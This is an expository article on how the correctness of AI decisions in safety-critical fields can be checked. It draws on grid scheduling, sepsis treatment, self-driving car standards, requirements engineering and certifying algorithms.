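# Verifying the correctness of AI decisions in safety-critical fields

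## What is being checked when an AI system's decision is checked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in decisions where a mistake can kill people or do great damage. They recommend drug doses, schedule power stations, brake cars, draft engineering designs and advise pilots. Methods for checking whether these decisions are correct come largely from two older disciplines. Software verification studies whether a program does what its makers specified. Dependability engineering deals with aircraft controls, reactor shutdown equipment and other systems that people need good reasons to trust.

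Both disciplines developed around programs that engineers write line by line and can read afterwards. In a machine-learning system, a training procedure instead adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a collection of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the inner workings of such systems as opaque, because developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment.

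A decision output is what an AI system proposes or does in one case, such as a dose or a braking command. A decision scheme is a decision output with many connected parts that must work together, such as a treatment plan or a day's generation schedule. The design is everything that produced the output: the objective, the training data, the architecture, the trained weights, the surrounding software and the process people used to make them.

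### Two examples

Electricity grid operators decide in advance which power stations to switch on, and when, so that supply matches demand, a task called unit commitment. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) sets out the usual constraints. A generating unit must stay on for a minimum number of hours after it starts, and off for a minimum number after it stops. While it runs, its output must stay between a minimum and a maximum, and can change by only a limited amount from one hour to the next. Operators also have to commit before they fully know the demand.

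Normally they give the problem to a solver, a program that searches for the cheapest schedule within the constraints. The search grows so quickly with the number of units that solvers have trouble finishing in time. In *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment*, Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a neural network to propose the schedule. Their test system represents the Irish grid with 51 thermal units over 72 hours, so one schedule contains 51 × 72 = 3,672 on-or-off choices.

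This is still at the research stage. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities today use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use.

A short program can check most of what matters in a finished schedule, whether a neural network, a solver or an engineer wrote it. For each unit, the program compares the length of every unbroken run of "on" hours with that unit's minimum, then does the same for the "off" hours. If a unit must run for six hours once started and the schedule has it on for only four, the program rejects the schedule. It then keeps the on-or-off choices fixed and searches for output levels that meet demand in every hour without breaking any unit's limits, which is a quick, routine calculation.

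The other example is the treatment of sepsis in intensive care. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it is a leading cause of death in hospitals. Doctors treat the low blood pressure that sepsis can cause with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure), or both, and may later give diuretics to remove surplus fluid. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can contribute to irregular heart rhythms.

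Researchers have built AI systems that recommend these treatments. They often use reinforcement learning, which here means learning from past patients' records which sequences of actions tended to end well. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) report in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that no hospital has adopted one in practice. Critics found that early versions recommended nonsensical actions and too little treatment for the sickest patients.

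Suppose such a system recommends a litre of fluid now and no vasopressor. A program can confirm that a litre is within the hospital's permitted range, but not that it is better for this patient than half a litre. Studies show that some strategies are associated with lower mortality than others, but as Sivaraman and colleagues point out, the person deciding can't necessarily know which option is better at the time. Seeing how the patient does after a litre doesn't settle the question either, because the doctor can't see what would have happened after half a litre.

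A forecast can be compared with what later happened, but a treatment recommendation is harder to check because no record shows the outcome of a treatment the doctor didn't give. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes an early study in which Celi and colleagues used the first 24 hours of data from 3,014 intensive-care patients to predict their fluid needs on the second day, with an accuracy of 77.8%. Those predictions could be compared with the second day's records.

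### The output, the trained model and the process

Checking an AI decision can mean examining any of three objects, and an example from arithmetic shows why the choice matters. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) discusses a computer at Dijkstra's university that, according to its documentation, had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. It is easy to check one product by redoing the multiplication another way. But checking the circuit by trying every product would take some 11,400 years, because there are 2⁵⁴ pairs of factors (about 18 million billion) and each multiplication takes 20 microseconds.

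The circuit would perform almost none of those multiplications in its working life. Its users still need every one to be right, because they don't know in advance which ones they will use. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that such a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to examine its structure.

A trained model raises the same problem on a larger scale. The scheduling network's input is 72 hourly values each for demand, sun and wind, or 216 numbers. If each number could take only ten values, there would be 10²¹⁶ possible inputs. Examining the network's structure also helps less than it did with the multiplier, because an engineer had designed the multiplier's circuit for a purpose that other engineers could follow.

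An assessor can also examine how people made the system. Za'ter and colleagues took 2,620 example cases from a competition and varied the demand, sun and wind figures to produce more than 420,000 cases. In training, they penalised the system more for leaving out a needed generator than for including an unnecessary one, because an omission can cause a shortage while an extra generator only costs money. They then tested the system on 500 of the competition's cases. An assessor might approve of the penalty and still ask how far those 500 differed from the cases used to build the training set. Answering that requires records as well as the system's schedules, and such records are often missing. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

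The table applies the distinction to both examples. The operating domain, in its last column, is the stated conditions under which the makers intend the system to work.

| Object of the check | Power scheduling | Sepsis treatment | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision output | Does tomorrow's schedule satisfy every constraint? | Is this dose within limits, and does a doctor agree with it? | This decision is acceptable |
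| The trained model | Could any forecast lead to a schedule that breaks a constraint? | Could any patient record lead to a dose outside the limits? | Every decision in the operating domain is acceptable |
| The development process | Where did the training cases come from, and who chose the test cases? | Whose records did the system learn from, and what counted as a good outcome? | The makers took care, so mistakes in the design are less likely |

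### Requirements, specifications and checkers

A requirement is what must be true in the world for the decision to be acceptable. People usually state it in ordinary language, such as "nobody should lose power tomorrow because too little electricity is generated." A specification is a precise, checkable statement meant to capture the requirement. The scheduler's specification consists of the minimum running times, the output and ramping limits, and the balance of supply and demand in each hour. Fidelity is how well the specification captures the requirement.

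The model used to check a decision rarely matches the real system perfectly. Za'ter and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed perfect forecasts of demand, sun and wind, and left the transmission network out of their model. A schedule could satisfy all their constraints and still leave a town without power because the wind dropped or a line could not carry enough electricity.

Verification shows that something meets its specification. Validation shows that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real need. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that only verification can, in principle, be perfectly accurate. Validation depends on assumptions about the world around the system, and they rank finding and stating those assumptions among the most difficult and error-prone parts of the engineering effort. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, similarly objects to the idea that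 people will "just" tell an AI what they need, because stating needs precisely is one of the hardest jobs in software engineering.

These terms are used loosely in practice. *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026) describes an optional "validation" step that confirms that a finished schedule still satisfies the operating and network constraints, which is verification under the definitions above.

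A checker is a program that checks one output against a specification and accepts or rejects it. It is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification, though it may also reject good outputs. For example, Za'ter and colleagues' test system includes batteries, and a checker that ignored them would reject some schedules in which a battery covers a brief shortage. This would be wasteful, but it would not let a bad schedule through.

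Testers also need an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a given output is right. The checker itself can serve as the oracle for the scheduling constraints. The sepsis recommender has no oracle of comparable quality, and having many test cases does not provide one.

### Why a scheme is harder than a single decision

A decision scheme is right only if all its parts are. Dijkstra gave the arithmetic for programs. If each of N components is correct with probability *p*, the chance that the whole is correct is something like

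P = *p*ᴺ.

Meyer assumes that components fail independently. With *p* = 0.999, P is about 0.37 for 1,000 components and below 0.01 for 5,000. By the same formula, for 1,000 components to all work correctly 99% of the time, each can fail only about once in 100,000 cases.

Real schemes don't follow the formula closely. Za'ter and colleagues' network matched the solver's schedule in about 98% of its on-or-off choices. If mismatches were independent, all 3,672 choices would match with a probability of about 10⁻³². Yet 158 of the 500 test schedules (31.6%) were feasible, meaning they broke no constraint. One likely reason is that mistakes cluster. For example, scheduling a unit to start three hours late produces three wrong entries. Another is that a choice can differ from the solver's without being bad. When the researchers passed the network's proposals through repair rules and then to a solver,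 about a fifth of the resulting schedules were cheaper than those the solver found unaided.

So *p*ᴺ shows why scale matters, but it is a poor forecast for any particular system. Even at 98% accuracy, more than two thirds of the schedules were unusable. In one case, the network agreed with the solver on 98.7% of the entries, but the schedule still broke the minimum running and resting times.

Checking the accuracy of each part separately also misses conflicts between parts that are reasonable on their own. Giving a patient generous fluids may be defensible, and so may withholding diuretics, but doing both can leave the patient with fluid in the lungs. Similar conflicts can arise between organisations. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes simulations in which the performance of a whole grid began to decline as more of its operators gained AI, partly because the operators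 without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. A check on a scheme therefore has to cover how its parts interact with each other and with what surrounds them, and somebody has to decide how far to trace those interactions.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers use the terms fault, error and failure to describe how a design flaw leads to harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it is dormant until it produces one.

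Suppose a scheduler's training cases include no cold week without wind. That omission is a fault, and it lies dormant through a mild autumn. When such a week arrives in January, the scheduler leaves off three units that the grid needs, which is an error. If the schedule goes out unchanged and supply falls short, the result is a failure. If a later step switches the units back on, there is no failure, but the fault is still there. Avižienis and colleagues add that a service can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification did not properly describe the system's purpose.

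Correct outputs reveal little about a design because its faults can lie dormant. When Za'ter and colleagues added simple rules that lengthen runs that are too short and switch on cheap units where capacity is lacking, all 500 test schedules were feasible. Someone who saw only the repaired schedules could not have told that the network alone had produced 158 feasible ones, or how the network and rules together would perform in a week unlike any of the 500. A system can also reach right answers for wrong reasons, and inspecting the answers may not reveal this.

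Evidence about a system's design does not establish that a particular decision is correct. Developers may choose their data well, test honestly and review every line of code, and the system can still produce a bad schedule tomorrow because the review missed a fault or somebody supplied a wrong demand forecast. A mathematical proof about every input would cover tomorrow's schedule too, but only for the properties in its specification and the conditions in its operating domain. Checking outputs is therefore different from checking the design, and in general the result of one does not imply the result of the other.

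What needs to be checked depends on who is asking. A grid operator on shift needs to know whether tonight's schedule is correct, and a sound checker is enough for her even if the network that produced the schedule is poor. A regulator deciding whether to approve the scheduler for the next ten years needs to know about schedules it hasn't produced yet. Aviation regulators are in that position. They allow catastrophic failures no more than about once in a billion flight hours, so they look at how engineers designed and built the system as well as at its test results. A doctor using a sepsis recommender is in a harder position, because no checker can settle whether the recommended dose is the best one. She has to rely much more on evidence about the system in general. For treatment policies learned from past records, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* calls for careful validation and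 prospective evaluation (trials on new patients) before any hospital deploys them.

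## What makes a decision correct?

People judge decisions by at least six standards, which can conflict even in a single case. For example, a doctor who asks whether a recommended dose is correct may be asking whether it is within the hospital's limits or whether it is the best treatment for her patient. A dose can be within the limits without being the best treatment.

Suppose a self-driving car detects a low shape in its lane at night. Its software estimates a 3% chance that the shape is a person, and the car brakes hard. The shape turns out to be a plastic bag, and the van behind bumps into the car.

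| Standard | A decision output is correct if | Verdict on the braking |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a specification | it satisfies a precise statement that somebody wrote beforehand | Correct, if the specification says to brake whenever the chance of a person exceeds 1% |
| Matching a later-established fact | the claim it makes or implies turns out to be true | Wrong: there was no person |
| Agreeing with experts | a named panel, given the same information, would choose it under an agreed voting rule | Depends on the panel |
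| Turning out well | the result that followed was good enough | Wrong: the van hit the car |
| Best choice on the information available | no other available option had a better expected result at the time | Correct, if a missed pedestrian is far worse than a needless stop |
| Standard of conduct | a person of the stated skill and care could reasonably have done the same | Correct, if a careful driver might have braked at that sight |

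The best-choice standard needs a formula to be exact. Let *x* be the information available at the time and *d* one of the options. Each outcome *o* that could follow has a value *u(o)* and a probability P(*o* | *x*, *d*). The expected value of the option is

V(*d*) = Σ P(*o* | *x*, *d*) · *u(o)*,

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. A decision is the best choice if no other option has a higher V.

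Two things in that definition are easy to get wrong. The probabilities have to be the ones the evidence supports, which may differ from the ones the system reports. Otherwise, a badly trained car that gave every pedestrian a 0.01% chance of being real would always be right to drive on. The information also has to include whatever the decision-maker could easily have found out. A doctor who never opens the patient's allergy record can't defend a prescription by saying she didn't know about the allergy.

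### Right predictions and right decisions

The car classified the shape as most likely not a person, and that classification was correct. Braking could still be the better decision, because hitting a person is much worse than braking unnecessarily.

Let *p* be the probability that an intervention is needed, A the cost of a needless intervention and B the cost of a missed one. Intervening costs (1 − *p*)A on average, and holding back costs *p*B. Intervening is therefore better when (1 − *p*)A < *p*B, which rearranges to

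*p* > A / (A + B).

If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and missing a pedestrian does 99 (B), the threshold for braking is 1/100, or 1%. B should count only the harm that intervening would have prevented. If braking would have turned a fatal collision into a minor one, B is the difference in harm between the two collisions.

If 1,000 encounters like the one with the bag each have a 3% chance of involving a person, about 30 will. A car that always brakes makes 970 needless stops, at a loss of 1 each, for a total of 970. A car that never brakes hits 30 people, at a loss of 99 each, for a total of 2,970. The second car's implied prediction that nobody is there is right 97% of the time, but its decisions cause about three times as much loss.

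The threshold depends on the circumstances. If a heavy lorry is following closely, the harm from a needless stop might be 20 instead of 1. The threshold then rises to 20/119, about 17%, so at 3% the car should keep going. Knowing a system's accuracy is therefore not enough to judge whether it decides well. Someone also has to assign numbers to the harm of jolting passengers and injuring pedestrians, and people can reasonably object to those numbers, particularly since the two groups bear different risks. The formula also allows only two options, but a real car could slow down gently while its sensors gather more information, which may be better than either.

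### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatments for a patient. Among patients like her, 90% survive with the first and 70% with the second, and the treatments are alike in every other way that matters to her. The doctor gives her the first, and she dies. The decision was wrong by the outcome standard but right given the information available.

A reviewer who judges decisions only by their outcomes will reject some good decisions and approve some bad ones. If the doctor gives 100 such patients the better treatment, about 10 will die, and the reviewer will mark those 10 good decisions as bad. If she gives all 100 the worse treatment, about 70 will survive, and the reviewer will approve 70 bad decisions.

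Survival rates can't be used to determine whether this particular patient would have lived on the other treatment, so the outcome standard can't rely on that comparison. Of 100 patients, 10 would die on the first treatment and 30 on the second. Those 10 may all be among the 30 who would die on the second treatment, or they may all be among the 70 who would survive on it. Even a trial that measured both rates exactly would be consistent with either possibility, because each patient receives one treatment and nobody sees what the other would have done.

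This is why the sepsis recommender in the previous section lacks a good oracle. Diagnostic systems often have one. For example, a biopsy, a laboratory test of a tissue sample, can show a week later whether a cancer diagnosis was right. For treatments, researchers can use past records to estimate how a whole treatment policy would have performed, but the estimate depends on assumptions and is an average over many patients.

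The unknown outcome of a rejected option is a smaller problem where people can calculate it. Engineers can work out from speed and distance whether a car would have hit a pedestrian if it hadn't braked. A grid operator can calculate what a rejected schedule would have cost. These calculations require a good model of how the world would have responded, which medicine rarely has for an individual patient.

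### Two good plans and a divided panel

Some decisions have several acceptable answers. Suppose two radiotherapy plans control a tumour equally well. The first carries a 4% risk of lasting bladder damage and an 8% risk of lasting bowel damage, and the second reverses these risks. The first is better for a patient who would mind bladder damage more, the second is better for a patient who would mind bowel damage more, and neither is better for a patient who would mind both equally.

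A hospital that tests an AI planner by comparing its plans with a specialist's would count a good plan as an error if it differed from the specialist's. The same problem arose with the power schedules in the previous section, some of which differed from the solver's schedule and were cheaper. A specification or a standard of conduct handles these cases more easily because it can accept a range of decisions. The best-choice standard gives a single answer only after someone has asked the patient what she cares about or assumed it.

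When experts disagree, whether a decision counts as correct can depend partly on which experts were available. Suppose three of five radiologists say a scan shows cancer, two say it doesn't, and the hospital treats the majority view as correct. If 60% of all equally qualified radiologists would say the scan shows cancer, a randomly chosen panel of five would have a majority for cancer about 68% of the time and a majority against it about 32% of the time. An AI system that reported cancer would therefore be judged right by some panels and wrong by others for the same scan.

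The panel's judgment of the scan stands in for a fact, but other questions may have no fact behind them. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that an engineering requirement need not have a yes-or-no answer, since competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether an output meets it. The same could be true of a requirement that a treatment plan leave the patient with "an acceptable quality of life". If a panel splits three to two on that, further testing may not show which side was right, and recording the split would be more honest than converting it into a label of "correct".

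Experts who disagree about a diagnosis may still agree about what to do. Suppose three radiologists put the chance of cancer at 70% and two put it at 20%. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is warranted when the chance of cancer is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so all five should order one.

### From a requirement to a specification

Before a program can apply any of these standards, somebody has to write the standard down precisely. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson argued in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) that a specification ensures that a requirement is met only when combined with true assumptions about the world.

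They call such assumptions domain knowledge, which describes the world as it is regardless of the machine. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces their terms. Zave later summed up the paper's view by saying that requirements are about only the environment.

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) gives the example of a customer who wants a lift to travel up to a requested floor and stop there. The software can't observe the lift's position directly. It can only read the sensors and switch the motor on and off. Jackson therefore adds facts about the equipment. The sensor at each floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off.

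The specification can now be simple: when the sensor at the requested floor comes on, switch off the motor. The sensor comes on at 8.25 inches below the floor, the car rises another 8 inches, and it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. Jackson writes the general relationship as

E, S ⊢ R,

which means that the requirement R follows logically from the environment assumptions E and the specification S, with no further knowledge of the world.

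If the brakes wear and the car travels 12 inches after the motor switches off, it will stop 3.75 inches above the floor, and passengers may trip. The software still meets its specification, but E has become false, and a checker that compares the software only with S can't detect this.

Jackson adds that E must describe the world as it will be once the system is running, and that new systems can change traffic patterns and people's habits in ways that are very hard to predict. For example, a hospital might assume that a nurse will question any odd dose. That assumption could be true when the AI system arrives but false a year later, when the nurses have come to trust the system.

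Some requirements can't be met by any specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't identify who pressed the button or who left, so no software can do this. "Give this patient whichever treatment would have the better outcome for her" can't be met either, because nothing in her records shows which treatment that is. The hospital has to ask for something achievable instead, such as the treatment with the better expected outcome given her records, which is a different requirement.

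#### Fidelity and soundness

Two separate gaps can open between a requirement and a checker, one of fidelity and one of soundness.

Suppose a drug has a limit of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. If the specification's writer leaves out "per day", a sound checker will accept three full doses for one patient in one day. This is a fidelity failure, and proving that the program implements the specification wouldn't reveal it. If the specification is right but the program reads a weight in pounds as kilograms, it will allow an 80 kg patient, who weighs about 176 pounds, 1,760 mg instead of 800 mg. This is a soundness failure, and comparing the program with the specification can expose it.

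Tan notes that a proof can sometimes close the soundness gap but generally can't close the fidelity gap for requirements in ordinary language. A proof relates one precise statement to another, and a person's intention or a clause of a regulation isn't precise enough. Engineers can instead collect evidence by tracing each clause of the regulation to a line of the specification, trying out test cases, and having a second person derive the specification independently. An authorised person then approves the result. Tan treats this approval as a recorded act that doesn't prove fidelity, because the specification may still be imperfect. The exception is a requirement that was formal from the start, such as a published data format, which can itself serve as the specification.

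Dividing the checking between a program and a person can leave another gap. If a hospital tells its reviewers to look only at what the program doesn't cover, nobody checks anything that is missing from both the specification and the reviewers' instructions. Tan calls this review narrowing.

The fidelity gap can cancel the benefit of a perfect checker. Tan gives an equation for the case in which a sound checker admits some of an AI system's outputs and people handle the rest as well as they did before:

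change in success rate = *a* × (*q* − γ).

Here *a* is the share of cases in which the checker accepts the AI's output, *q* is the share of those cases that the old process would have gotten wrong, and γ is the share of accepted outputs that meet the specification but not the requirement.

Suppose staff make mistakes in 5% of all cases but only 1% of easy ones, and the checker admits AI outputs in 8,000 easy cases out of 10,000. If γ is 2%, 160 of the admitted outputs fail the requirement, whereas staff would have made 80 mistakes in those cases. The new process therefore raises the error rate across all 10,000 cases by 0.8 percentage points, even though the checker never makes an error. Comparing the 2% with the staff's overall 5% would wrongly suggest that the AI had helped.

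Both *q* and γ are hard to measure. When the AI handles a case, the result the old process would have produced is another outcome nobody sees. In addition, γ has no meaning where the requirement lacks a yes-or-no answer.

### The careful and competent driver

British regulators are now trying to make a standard of conduct precise enough to test. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim requires a comparison with conditions that nobody will observe.

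The statement isn't final. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026) and consulted on it until 9 September. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027. In October, techUK, a technology trade body that supports the draft, reported that the department was moving on to analysing the responses (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before ministers can authorise any vehicle under the Act.

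The choice of standard has a long history. The Law Commissions, which advise on changes to the law, put forward three candidates:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The average-driver standard concerns results across a fleet, so it can be assessed statistically. *Automated vehicles* cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't establish that a vehicle drives as well as a careful person.

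The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Early deployments in Britain will be too small to give statistically significant results, safety varies between types of road, and collision figures will be available only after the decision to authorise the vehicle. The draft therefore sets out ten principles, mostly about behaviour. Vehicles should obey traffic law, respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and operate only within the limits of their design.

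The phrase "careful and competent" remains vague. An earlier call for evidence produced lists of good driving habits but no clear definition. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping: a driver skilled enough to qualify for training as a driving examiner. An assessor could at least find such drivers and compare the vehicle with them. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules with much the same standard as the British Act. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also monitor how their vehicles perform after deployment, which would supply some of the outcome evidence that regulators lack beforehand.

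In Jackson's terms, the ten principles are an attempt at a specification (S), and safer roads are the requirement (R). The department links the two by saying that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as such drivers and will improve road safety overall. This is an assumption about the world, and the department's own consultation gives reasons to question it. Automated vehicles may create new kinds of risk in mixed traffic, and one respondent warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around automated vehicles that drive very cautiously.

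There are also disputes about whether the draft is faithful to the Act. Under the draft, vehicles should be "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and others at particular risk. *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, by the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne, reports their firm's objection that this wording appears weaker than the standard in the Act. A vehicle could perhaps meet the draft principle without meeting the Act's standard.

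However it is worded, a standard that asks only what a careful human driver would have done could also excuse a car for ignoring its own sensors. Suppose a car's radar detects a child behind a hedge where no human driver could see her. A careful person would drive on, having no reason to slow down, but braking is the better choice given the information available to the car. Several respondents to the government's call for evidence thought the standard unambitious given what the vehicles can do. The department replied that nobody had defined or measured a higher standard, and that a stricter British one would delay vehicles it expects to make the roads safer.

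The law applies a different standard to compensation. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays when a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the injured person doesn't necessarily have to prove negligence. The insurer would therefore have to pay even if the car drove faultlessly. The two standards are compatible because one determines which vehicles may use the road and the other determines who bears the loss after a crash.

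### Is meeting the specification enough?

There is a good case for calling an output "correct" only if it meets its specification. This is the only standard that a program can apply to a single decision before anybody acts on it, and a second program written from the same specification should give the same result. It also divides the work sensibly. Jackson observes that a specification lets programmers reason about the software without studying the world it will enter, while people who know that world can reason about the requirement without studying the software.

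Another argument for the specification standard is that a machine can use the other standards only after they have been turned into specifications. The best-choice standard becomes "brake when the chance of a person exceeds 1%", for example, and the expert standard becomes "match the majority of this panel". On this view, the other standards are only proposals about what to specify.

That argument establishes that a machine can check a decision only against a specification, but not that meeting the specification is what people want from a decision. When engineers ask whether 1% is the right threshold, they weigh how bad each of the two mistakes would be, and they need a standard other than the specification to judge whether they have done so properly.

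If correctness meant only meeting the specification, some disasters would also count as correct behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that each meet their own requirements, and that those requirements may themselves be faulty. In the lift with worn brakes, the software met its specification, but the lift as a whole did not keep its passengers safe.

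How exact a specification can be depends on its subject. In a separate article on program verification, Jackson points out that some specifications are purely mathematical, such as one for finding the smallest convex shape that encloses a set of points. These can be as exact as the program. Where software deals with the physical world, he considers the formalisation inevitably imperfect. Most safety-critical decisions deal with the physical world, although parts of them, such as the arithmetic of a dose, are purely mathematical.

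Complete specifications are even harder to write for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that such systems decide what to do while they run, in settings that nobody fully modelled in advance. Engineers can't list the right action for every situation, but they can still specify limits. A hospital might let an agent reorder drugs freely, provided that spending stays within budget and no ward runs short. An order within both limits could still be a poor one if it ties up money in drugs that will expire before anyone needs them.

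"Meets the specification" is therefore best treated as a precise claim that is narrower than "correct". If a program has only checked that a dose is within the permitted range, a hospital that logs the dose as "correct" may mislead the next doctor who reads the record.

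## When can a decision be checked without trusting the system that made it?

A user can check a decision without trusting the system that made it if a simple program can confirm that the output meets its specification. When the output alone isn't enough, the system can sometimes supply extra information, called a certificate, that makes the check easy. An algorithm that supplies a certificate with every output is called a certifying algorithm.

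*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) introduces the idea with a colouring puzzle, which can also be stated as a storage problem. Suppose a warehouse has two rooms, and certain pairs of chemicals would react dangerously if stored in the same room. A program reads the list of dangerous pairs and outputs whether two rooms are enough to separate every pair.

If the chemicals can be stored safely in two rooms, the program can return a room for each chemical, and the user checks that no dangerous pair shares a room. If they can't, it can return a loop with an odd number of dangerous pairs, such as A with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. If A goes in room 1, then B must go in room 2, C in room 1, D in room 2 and E in room 1. That puts E in the same room as A, so no arrangement can work, however many other chemicals there are.

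The user only has to understand why an odd loop makes two rooms impossible. She doesn't need to know how the program finds such a loop, or that one always exists when two rooms are too few, which is harder to prove.

In general, the program receives an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a certificate *w*. If *x* satisfies the precondition (whatever the program assumes about its inputs) and the checker accepts (*x*, *y*, *w*), then *y* is a correct output for *x*. Mehlhorn's lecture slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, give the condition in reverse, saying that if *y* is wrong, no *w* should pass. An untrusted AI system can therefore supply the certificate. A bad certificate may lead the checker to reject a correct output, but it can't make a sound checker accept a wrong one.

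The approach grew out of a bug in a software library called LEDA. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes how LEDA had a program for deciding whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. In 1993, a researcher sent LEDA's makers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a network that the program had reported couldn't be drawn this way, along with a drawing that had no crossings. It took them some days to find the mistake. They then changed the program to support each "no" by identifying a small part of the network that can't be drawn without crossings.

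McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for finding shortest routes and maximum flows through networks. They also prove that any deterministic program can be made to certify its outputs in a weak sense. But their construction is artificial and needs a formal proof that the program is correct, which neural network developers rarely have.

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) proposed an earlier method that checks an ordinary program's answers without certificates, partly by running the same program on further inputs. A research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, gives the example of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. If the program answers "identical" and shows which points correspond, the checker compares the connections.

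If the program answers "different", the checker can secretly pick one of the two networks at random, shuffle its names, and ask whether the result is identical to the first network. A correct program will answer yes exactly when the checker picked the first. But if the two networks were identical, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program has only a 50% chance of answering as expected. A program that wrongly answered "different" has a 1/2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of passing 20 such rounds.

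### What the user still has to trust

A certificate lets the user trust a small program instead of a complicated one, but small programs have bugs too. Alkassar and colleagues found that a published checker for pairing problems was missing one of the tests it was supposed to run.

Suppose an airline wants as many two-pilot crews as possible from Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, and the only permitted pairs are Ann–Ben, Ben–Cat and Cat–Dan. The certificate is the fact that every permitted pair includes Ben or Cat, which proves there can be at most two crews. A faulty program might return Ann–Ben and Ben–Cat, which matches the maximum of two but uses Ben twice. The published checker would have accepted this answer because it didn't test whether anyone appeared twice.

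Alkassar and colleagues wrote a complete checker and used verification software to prove that any pairing it accepts is as large as possible. They thought the tools of the time made such proofs feasible for checkers but not for complex algorithms. A user of a proven checker must still trust the computer that runs it, the input data and the specification.

### A grid schedule with a proof of its cost

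Suppose demand for the next hour is 150 MW. Plant 1 costs 20 per megawatt-hour and plant 2 costs 50, and each can supply up to 100 MW. An AI system proposes 100 MW from plant 1 and 50 MW from plant 2, which costs 100 × 20 + 50 × 50 = 4,500.

The user can easily check that this schedule is permissible by confirming that the outputs add up to 150 and neither exceeds 100. To check that it is the cheapest, the user has to rule out every other schedule. The system can help by also providing two dual values, 50 for demand and 30 for plant 1's limit. These are roughly what one more megawatt of demand would cost and what one more megawatt of capacity at plant 1 would save.

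Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the outputs of the two plants in any permissible schedule. Since 20 = 50 − 30,

cost = 20*g*₁ + 50*g*₂ = 50(*g*₁ + *g*₂) − 30*g*₁.

The outputs add up to 150 and *g*₁ is at most 100, so

cost ≥ 150 × 50 − 100 × 30 = 4,500.

No permissible schedule can cost less than 4,500, and the proposed one costs exactly that. The checker can confirm this without searching for alternatives. It checks that the dual values for the plants' limits aren't negative, and that the demand value minus each plant's limit value is no more than that plant's cost (50 − 30 = 20 for plant 1, and 50 − 0 = 50 for plant 2). Then it compares the 4,500 bound with the proposed schedule's cost.

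Poor dual values that pass the tests still give a valid lower bound on the cost, but a weaker one. Suppose the system had given 60 for demand, 40 for plant 1's limit and 10 for plant 2's limit. These also pass the tests, but the bound is only 60 × 150 − 40 × 100 − 10 × 100 = 4,000. The user would then know only that the schedule costs at most 500 more than the cheapest one.

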